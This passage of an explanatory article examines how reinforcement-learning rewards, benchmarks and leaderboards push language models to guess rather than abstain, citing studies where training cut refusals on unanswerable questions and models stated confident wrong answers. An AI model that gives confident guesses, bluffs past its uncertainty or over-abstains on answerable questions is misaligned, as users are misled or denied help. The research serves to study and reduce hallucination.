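|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 9 | −2.25 | +6.75 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 multiplies both each reward's difference from the group average and the standard deviation by nine, so their ratio stays the same. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models that work with images, proves that GRPO's advantages never change when all of a group's rewards are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Researchers have found the same problem with other small reward terms. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that the weight on a bonus for good predictions cancels out in groups where every attempt at the task fails. In *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), the penalty for an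 unnecessary image lookup cancels out when every response in the group is correct.

The division can even reverse the incentive. Suppose the penalty is only 0.01, so that answering has a higher average reward than abstaining whenever p is above about 1%, and the model's chance of being right is 5%. If four of the eight responses are attempts, about 81% of groups will contain no right answer. In those groups, the division turns a 0.01-point difference in reward into an advantage of +1 for each abstention and −1 for each error. When one attempt is right, each abstention has an advantage of only about −0.37. Across all groups with four attempts, abstentions average about +0.74, so training favours them even though answering has the higher average reward. Without the division, they would average −0.02, and training would correctly favour answering.

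*AlphaBet* (2026) found a related distortion in practice. It trained a language model to forecast events under scoring rules that give the highest average score for reporting true probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts steadily worse and too extreme, though the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. Developers who want L to reflect the user's loss therefore have good reason to leave out the division, or at least to keep the penalty outside it, as *When Should a VLM Look?* does with its own penalty.

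A penalty also works only if the model sometimes abstains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) scores a right answer at 1 − t, an error at −t and an abstention at 0, which is the penalty reward on another scale. This scoring subtracts t from every answer, right or wrong. If all eight responses in a group are answers, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels t, so the group does not reinforce abstaining at any threshold. A model that has almost stopped saying "I don't know" will therefore be slow to relearn it from a penalty alone.

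### What outcome rewards do to abstention

A controlled experiment fits this account closely. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". With no penalty for errors, the model abstained on almost none of the puzzles, easy or hard, and got about 15% wrong. The same model learned to abstain when errors carried a penalty, so it was capable of abstaining.

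Training can also make a model less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with a binary reward on about 40,000 maths problems, all of which had answers. They used PPO, which compares each response with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group mean. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including maths problems with missing information and factual questions such as where all aliens live. Every model refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, refused 30% of unanswerable maths word problems before training and 8% after.

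They also repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, on which "I don't know" scored 1.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable maths, standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Refusals on unanswerable factual questions, standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
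| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The training contained only maths, so the effect on factual questions supports the idea that a habit of answering or refusing can spread between subjects. The smallest model hardly responded to the 10% mixture, but it learned to refuse when the share rose to 30%. With the new mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 90% to 85%, and some models lost up to 10 points on a harder competition set.

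The scores stayed at 0 and 1 throughout, so a binary grader can teach a model to refuse when refusal is the correct answer. In the standard run, no question rewarded refusal. But adding unanswerable problems does not remove the incentive to guess when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, because "I don't know" still scores the same as an error.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect across 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Some have false premises, some omit essential details, and some concern things nobody knows. Abstention here includes asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

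AbstentionBench reports that abstention fell by an average of 24% after reasoning training. The figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary instruction-following models they were built on. This is only indirect evidence about outcome rewards, because both models learned from worked examples of reasoning, not from reinforcement learning of their own.

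The Tülu 3 models provide a more direct test because their developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and during training on preferences between pairs of responses. It then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards for maths and instruction-following. A larger version of the model showed the same pattern. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, so training without outcome rewards can also make a model less willing to abstain.

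Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This suggests that part of the problem is a trained habit of answering, not just a failure to notice uncertainty.

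Outcome training also makes models better at their tasks, so a model that answers more often doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off. Chen and Li measured both effects when they trained Qwen3-8B with a binary reward on 400 maths problems, under a tight limit on response length. Before training, the model often reached the limit without giving a valid answer. After training, it did so less often, and it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

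| Test set | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | User gains only if H is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 28.6% | 41.4% | 10.6% | 18.9% | about 1.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 22.7% | 29.3% | 18.7% | 30.3% | about 0.6 |

The last column shows the rise in right answers divided by the rise in wrong ones, assuming that a missing answer neither helps nor harms the user. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the training helped only users for whom a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. Most of the missing answers were unfinished responses rather than deliberate abstentions, but the binary reward treated both the same.

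Training can also distort the confidence a model would need to decide when to abstain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, rewarding only correctness, and tested it on a 2024 competition. Accuracy improved, but average confidence also rose, and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts comparing GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities were less reliable.

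### Why the guesses sound sure

Outcome rewards also affect how a model phrases its guesses. An exact-match grader compares the response, or a final answer extracted from it, with a reference answer. If the grader extracts only the date from "I think it was 30 September, but I'm not sure", the hedge doesn't affect the score. If it compares the whole response, the hedge causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that binary scoring encourages a specific bluff such as "September 30" over "Sometime in autumn", which might well be true but would not match the reference.

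Exact matching gives a model no reason to hedge and sometimes discourages it. Human raters and model judges can discourage it too. Mohamadi and colleagues note that training on human preferences may treat abstention as unhelpful. Kalai and colleagues found that the grading instructions for WildBench, a test in which a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, may put "I don't know" below a fair response containing a hallucination. These observations show how a judge could favour confident errors, but not how often that happens. The preference stage of Tülu 3's training mostly increased abstention, which suggests that the effect depends on the preferences in the data.

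In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, each in a complete form and in a form without its main subject. For example, a question asking which tribe Geronimo led became a question about "this chief". They did not ask the models to state their confidence. Human raters marked the answers right or wrong and coded the wording that users would see.

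They found that 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The 75.3% consisted of 2.1% that used emphatic words such as "definitely" and 73.2% in a middle category, which covered plain statements and answers with milder qualifiers like "likely".

Hedges were somewhat informative, since the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so a user could not safely assume that an unhedged answer was right. Removing the subject of a question made errors more common but did not clearly make the models more likely to hedge them. When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise usually answered as though the question were complete.

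The study measured behaviour but did not test its cause. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. The results are consistent with training on a reward that ignores uncertainty, but also with the model having learned its tone from encyclopedias, which rarely hedge facts such as dates of birth.

### The errors that pretraining leaves behind

Models make up birthdays even before reinforcement learning begins, so outcome rewards cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues trace these early errors to pretraining and prove a lower limit on their rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that cannot be inferred from other facts. The result is more surprising because it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

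Let N be the number of training examples, and let s be the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, a base model, meaning one that has completed only pretraining, has an error rate of at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each give to the responses that the model rates as relatively likely.

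If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure leaves out the formula's correction terms, which lower it to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million examples.

The facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts are missing from it altogether. This follows from an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample have turned up only once, roughly a fifth of the next items will be new. The model could memorise the facts that appear once, so those aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, but training gives it no clue to a birthday that is missing from the data. A calibrated base model still answers questions about missing birthdays roughly as often as the training text answers such questions, so most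 of its answers to them will be wrong.

The limit is nearly exact. In the supplement to their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With at least 99% probability, its error rate is at most s plus a term that shrinks towards zero as N grows.

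A model can escape the limit by being badly calibrated in this sense. For example, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text poorly. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training doesn't have to keep δ small, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

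Pretraining explains why a model lacks some facts, why its false answers are plausible, and why it gets obscure people's birthdays wrong more often than Einstein's. It also explains some errors that have little to do with guessing, such as popular misconceptions copied from the training text. Post-training often reduces these errors. But pretraining cannot explain why the same model abstains less after further training. An outcome reward that gives no credit for abstaining would produce that change.

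Shi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to refuse 70% of the unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning and 92% afterwards. As a rough estimate for this one model, pretraining and earlier post-training produced most of the tendency not to refuse, and the outcome reward, applied only to problems with answers, added 22 percentage points.

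## Tests that pay for guesses, and whether stating the penalty helps

Developers publish their models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and leaderboards rank the models by those results. The developer sets the model's training reward, but a developer who wants a high rank is also an agent, with the benchmark's designers as the principal.

Kalai and colleagues point out that developers also use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model by accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and keeps the one that scores higher. The version that guesses more has an advantage, even if no training reward favoured guessing.

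Developers run many of these tests themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The early copies listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy saved about two hours after OpenAI announced the post listed 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. Published scores depend on the developer's decisions, though these changes are not evidence of cheating.

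### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, to see what each gives for "I don't know".

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Multiple-choice exams | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Maths problems | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Reasoning problems | None |
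| IFEval | Writing text that follows set instructions | None intended |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | None in the main score |
| WildBench | Real user requests, scored from 1 to 10 | A little |

Even WildBench may score an abstention below a flawed answer. The sample is small, but it covers tests that developers cared about. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

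Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain why this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error without hallucinating.

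The table below shows the effect of accuracy scoring with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The prompt left out the scoring rule in the first two rows and stated in the last two that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Rule not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Rule not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
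| o4-mini | Only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt leaves out the rule, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it makes nearly four times as many errors. The two models would tie with a penalty of about 0.08 per error, and GPT-5-mini would lead with any larger penalty. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8, so both would do worse than a model that never answered.

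GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the prompt told it to guess, so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining. The extra guesses added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones per hundred questions, so they would help a user only if the user's loss H were below about 0.1.

### Prizes for first place

Accuracy scoring rewards guessing even when nobody compares models. A leaderboard adds another incentive if most of the benefit goes to the top model. The developer's benefit is then roughly the same for any score below the leader's and jumps once the score passes it. For a developer who is behind, this is much like holding a call option whose strike price is the leader's score. The developer loses almost nothing by falling further behind, so a wider spread of possible scores helps.

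In a forecasting contest, two forecasters each state the probability that it will rain tomorrow, and both know that the true chance is 70%. The organiser deducts from each forecaster's score the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A forecaster who cares only about the average score does best by saying 70%.

Now suppose that only the better score wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties. If both forecasters say 70%, each has an even chance of winning. But a forecaster who says 71% instead will win whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time, and their average deduction rises by only 0.0001. The rival can then say 72%, and so on up to 100%. At that point neither gains by lowering their forecast, because a lower forecast would win only if it stayed dry. The contest therefore leads both forecasters to claim certainty, even though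 the scoring rule alone rewards honesty.

A contest can undo an error penalty in the same way. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. A developer's model is 2 points behind the leader with ten questions left, and has a 40% chance of being right on each. If the model abstains on all ten, it loses. If it answers all ten, its score falls by 2 points on average, but it overtakes the leader if it gets at least seven right, which happens about 5.5% of the time. A developer who cares only about first place would prefer the model to guess. The leader's developer would prefer its model to abstain on the same questions and keep the lead.

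This matters less on long tests, where luck averages out. If the trailing model had 1,000 such questions left, guessing on all of them would lower its score by about 200 points, give or take 31, leaving it almost no chance of catching up. Short tests and repeated attempts leave more room for luck. On a 30-problem maths competition, the score of a model with an even chance on each problem would typically vary by about 9 percentage points between runs. A developer who ran the test five times and published the best result would overstate the model's accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points on average.

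Guessing also raises the average score on an accuracy leaderboard, so developers at any rank have a reason to encourage it. Competition mainly gives them more to lose from restraint, since a method that removes many errors but also a few right answers can lower a developer's rank.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Test designers usually apply error penalties after the model has answered, so the model cannot take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalties beforehand. They call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it does not. A student who knows the marking scheme can guess in one exam and leave blanks in another, and an open rubric lets a model adapt in the same way.

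They wanted to know which kind of test would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucinations. They chose a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the first answer stands. Otherwise the response is "I don't know".

In February 2026 they ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. The prompt was just the question with closed rubrics, and with open rubrics it also stated the credit for abstaining, at the levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives average scores per question at the two lowest penalties.

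| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
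| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. A user would be better off with the check if H were above about 0.23. For Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold is about 0.53, because it lost more right answers for each error avoided. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for both models.

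With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt it. But the check also helps in the second column, where the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so deducting a point for errors was enough to reverse the ranking there. Stating the rule makes the decisive difference only at a penalty of zero, where the method was also different. Since abstaining couldn't earn any points, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of saying "I don't know". The gains of 0.01 to 0.02 in the third column therefore come from a second attempt at the question. They do show that a developer can use the same pair of answers to raise accuracy when errors aren't penalized and to avoid errors when they are.

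Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised. They used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the results are not a controlled comparison of the four models. The check also needs at least two answers and a judgement for every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to normal use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A closed test with suitable penalties could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, though setting those penalties is hard. Marking every response as right, wrong or an abstention also gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

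### Why models respond in some tests and not in others

Open rubrics are useful only if models adjust to them. In the same experiment, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Stating the penalty of 1, without the consistency check, raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46. The models still adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

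Mohamadi and colleagues found that models made almost no adjustment for a stated penalty. They gave 11 models questions from GSM8K, the medical question set MedQA, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They told the models that they could abstain and that a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. A model that is wrong on 10% of questions and never abstains breaks even at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 100, it loses 9.1 points per question on average.

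Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got a similar result with penalties from 0.1 to 100 on GSM8K, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They also asked the models how confident they were, which makes it possible to tell whether a model answers because it is wrongly confident or answers despite low confidence.

Models often failed to act on their stated confidence, and that confidence was often too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, the confidence threshold for answering is at least 0.91. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was only 0.67, yet its decisions matched the rule of answering only when its stated confidence reached the threshold just 26% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule for it, its average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that makes different penalties comparable. The same procedure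 improved the scores of all ten models in their main results, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because they were often highly confident in wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, stated an average confidence of 0.91 on a test where it was nearly always wrong.

Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues caution that the confidence a model states may not be its real estimate, so its decisions might fit some internal probability better than the stated one.

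The age of the models might explain part of the disagreement with the *Nature* experiment. Mohamadi and colleagues tested older systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of those in the study by Wang and colleagues were small or inexpensive. But GPT-5-mini appears in both sets of studies. It declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without any instruction about scoring, and nearly stopped declining when told to guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, it kept answering under heavy penalties. Its behaviour depends strongly on the kind of question and the wording of the prompt.

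The kind of question probably matters more. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the years in which someone was vice president, and a model that doesn't know the fact has little basis for an answer. On a maths or science problem, a model can always reason to some answer, and on a multiple-choice question the right answer is one of the options. Training may also have taught models to treat these formats as exams. Difficulty alone can't explain the pattern, because the models in the study by Wang and colleagues found Humanity's Last Exam extremely hard and still answered.

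The prompts also differed. Those in the *Nature* experiment included a credit for abstaining, which gives the threshold directly, whereas a model has to calculate the threshold from a stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues tried the penalty wording on a small scale and saw similar performance, so wording may matter little for strong models on factual questions. None of the studies tested the same models on both kinds of question with both kinds of prompt, which would be the obvious way to settle it.

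Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Their evidence supports this for the reasoning tests they used, but the SimpleQA results show that the conclusion is too strong as a general claim.

### Credit for abstaining and the size of the stakes

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at which instructions make a model abstain. Its main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known subjects. A model first chose whether to answer. If it abstained, the researchers then made it give its best guess, to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

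Just giving the models permission to abstain had a very large effect. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when the prompt only asked for an answer, and 53% of those answers were wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B went from answering 96% of the questions to 0.2%, which made it useless. These models can abstain on factual questions, but they don't reliably do so at a sensible threshold.

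Zong and colleagues then stated payoffs, some of them extreme, for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results and the confidence threshold that each set of payoffs implies.

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold t | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.4 | −100 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
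| 1 | 40 | −1 | above 1 | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 changed almost nothing, while raising the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a large effect. Zong and colleagues infer that selective answering is far more sensitive to the credit than to the penalty.

In theory, a penalty for wrong answers and a credit for abstaining are equivalent only if they produce the same confidence threshold for answering, and these two do not. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the credit that matches a penalty of 100 is about 0.99. A credit of 40 makes abstaining better than even a certainly correct answer, so it should have affected the model more. The difference between the last two rows is therefore consistent with the equivalence.

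Each row on its own still departs from the theory. Under the penalty of 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when more than 99% sure, but it withheld no more errors than before. Under the credit of 40, it should never have answered, but it gave about two thirds of the right answers it could have given. When a right answer was worth 100 points, it should have answered almost everything, but it still withheld 40% of its errors.

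The model seems to respond more to the mention of a consequence than to its size. Introducing a penalty of 1 made GPT-5 mini abstain more at every level of credit that Zong and colleagues tried. Introducing a credit of 0.4 increased the share of errors withheld in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Zong and colleagues also found that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number barely changed behaviour, as the theory requires, although a model that ignored the size of the numbers would pass that test too.

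Zong and colleagues added five principles to the prompt, among them telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, this did more than adding the credit to concentrate abstentions on questions the models were likely to get wrong.

These results are less strange given that no algorithm adjusts the model according to the points described in a prompt, whereas a worker under a new contract expects to receive the money. The model's response depends on what earlier training taught it to do with such text. If that training rewarded answering regardless of the stakes described, there is no reason to expect the model to have learned to respond differently to a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 100.

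A developer can avoid relying on the model's arithmetic by collecting its stated confidence and applying the threshold in separate software, as Wang and colleagues did. Zong and colleagues compared this approach with their full prompt, having the model answer the same share of PopQA questions under each. For GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence did slightly better, with 32% of answers wrong compared with 36% for the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the prompt did better, with 52% wrong compared with 57%. Neither method makes a weak model reliable, since more than half of Llama's answers were wrong with both.

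### Scores on tests that deduct for errors

Some widely used tests now penalise errors. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, describes it as one of the tests in the company's revised overall index of model ability. Its inclusion partly answers the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that leaderboards rarely include tests of hallucination.

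Deducting points for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. In Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its net score of 20 ranked third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26).

Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the company's ranking with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. A model's approximate share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score.

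| Model | Version of the test | Right | Net score | Wrong, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original, April 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% |

Much of this improvement comes from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to give a right answer to about 21% of the questions, and on more than half of those it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis calls that proportion the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on the current version, both 4%, so they abstain on almost all the questions they don't answer correctly. But a low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

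OpenAI's models have also become more willing to abstain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on the original test was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The 2% figure in OpenAI's launch post is not comparable, because Artificial Analysis uses deliberately difficult questions and leaves right answers out of the calculation. A model that is nearly always right can therefore still have a high rate.

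Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so it would score higher on a leaderboard that measures only accuracy, even though its net score is slightly lower.

A penalty of 1 is still mild for many uses. In the earlier results described in the news article, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, against 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5, so Gemini got about 40% of all questions wrong and Opus about 33%. Gemini scores higher with a penalty of 1, but Opus overtakes it once the penalty is above about 1.5. If Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same responses under a penalty of 9, with 79% right and 12% wrong, it would score about −29, well below a model that never answered.

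## Penalties for wrong answers: how large, and what training with them does

Examiners dealt with guessing long before AI developers did. On a multiple-choice question with k options, a common rule gives 1 mark for the right option and nothing for a blank, and deducts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for a wrong option. A candidate who picks at random then earns, on average,

1/k × 1 − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0,

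which is also what a blank earns. With five options, the deduction is a quarter of a mark and the confidence threshold is 0.2.

*The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study of a Portuguese medical school, gives two reasons for deducting marks for wrong answers. The deduction removes the noise that lucky guesses add to the marks, and it encourages students to recognise what they don't know, as they will need to do as doctors. Without a deduction, students answer nearly every question. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking methods, Lindquist described an alternative in 1951 that deducts nothing and gives 1/k of a mark for each blank on a question with k options. Under both rules, answering raises a student's expected mark only when the chance of being right is above 1/k.

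The exam rule's mild deduction means that blind guessing gains nothing on average, but it still rewards poorly informed guesses. A candidate who can rule out two of the five options and guesses among the other three gains about 0.17 of a mark on average, despite being wrong two times in three. That suits an exam because a wrong answer there harms nobody.

### Candidates who leave too much blank

If candidates cared only about their average mark, they would answer whenever they were more than 1/k sure, but many skip some of these questions. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment with practice questions from an American history test. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences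 in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

Medical schools in several countries use a similar rule in progress tests, which include a question mark option for "I don't know". *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* reports that more risk-averse students tend to choose this option even when they have partial knowledge. According to the economics site VoxEU, a penalty makes marks more precise but can be unfair to cautious candidates.

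Penalties do not always cause this harm. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (Perrone and Funk, 2016) reports a field experiment with more than 500 microeconomics students at a Spanish university, whose final exam had one part with penalties and one without. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. High-ability students did relatively better with penalties. The results could differ because skipping a question loses little when the candidate's confidence is only slightly above the threshold for answering. On a five-option question, someone who is 30% sure loses an average of only 0.125 of a mark by skipping it.

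A model trained on average reward is not averse to this kind of risk, but the way it learns can still lead it to leave too many questions blank.

### How large the penalty must be

If the grader catches every error, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), or 3 for a threshold of 0.75. Graders miss some errors, though. Suppose the grader catches a wrong answer with chance d and otherwise scores it as right. The average reward for answering is then

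p + (1 − p) × [(1 − d) − dL].

The developer wants this to equal zero when p = t. Solving for the penalty gives

L = [t + (1 − t)(1 − d)] / [(1 − t)d].

For a threshold of 0.75, lowering d from 1 to 0.5 raises the required penalty from 3 to 7. A developer who kept the penalty at 3 would in effect lower the threshold to 0.5. If d is 0.5 and the penalty is below 1, even an answer sure to be wrong has a higher average reward than abstaining.

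The economist Gary Becker analysed the same trade-off for crime in 1968. He argued that deterrence depends on the chance of conviction as well as the punishment, so a government can spend less on catching offenders if it raises the fine. In the simplest version, the fine equals the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. The formula for L contains this fine. When the developer sets the threshold to match the user's loss H, the formula becomes

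L = H/d + (1 − d)/d.

The first term is Becker's fine. The second cancels the points that undetected errors earn, much as a fine for theft would have to account for what thieves keep when nobody catches them.

| Chance of catching an error, d | Becker's fine for H = 3 | Correction for undetected errors | Penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
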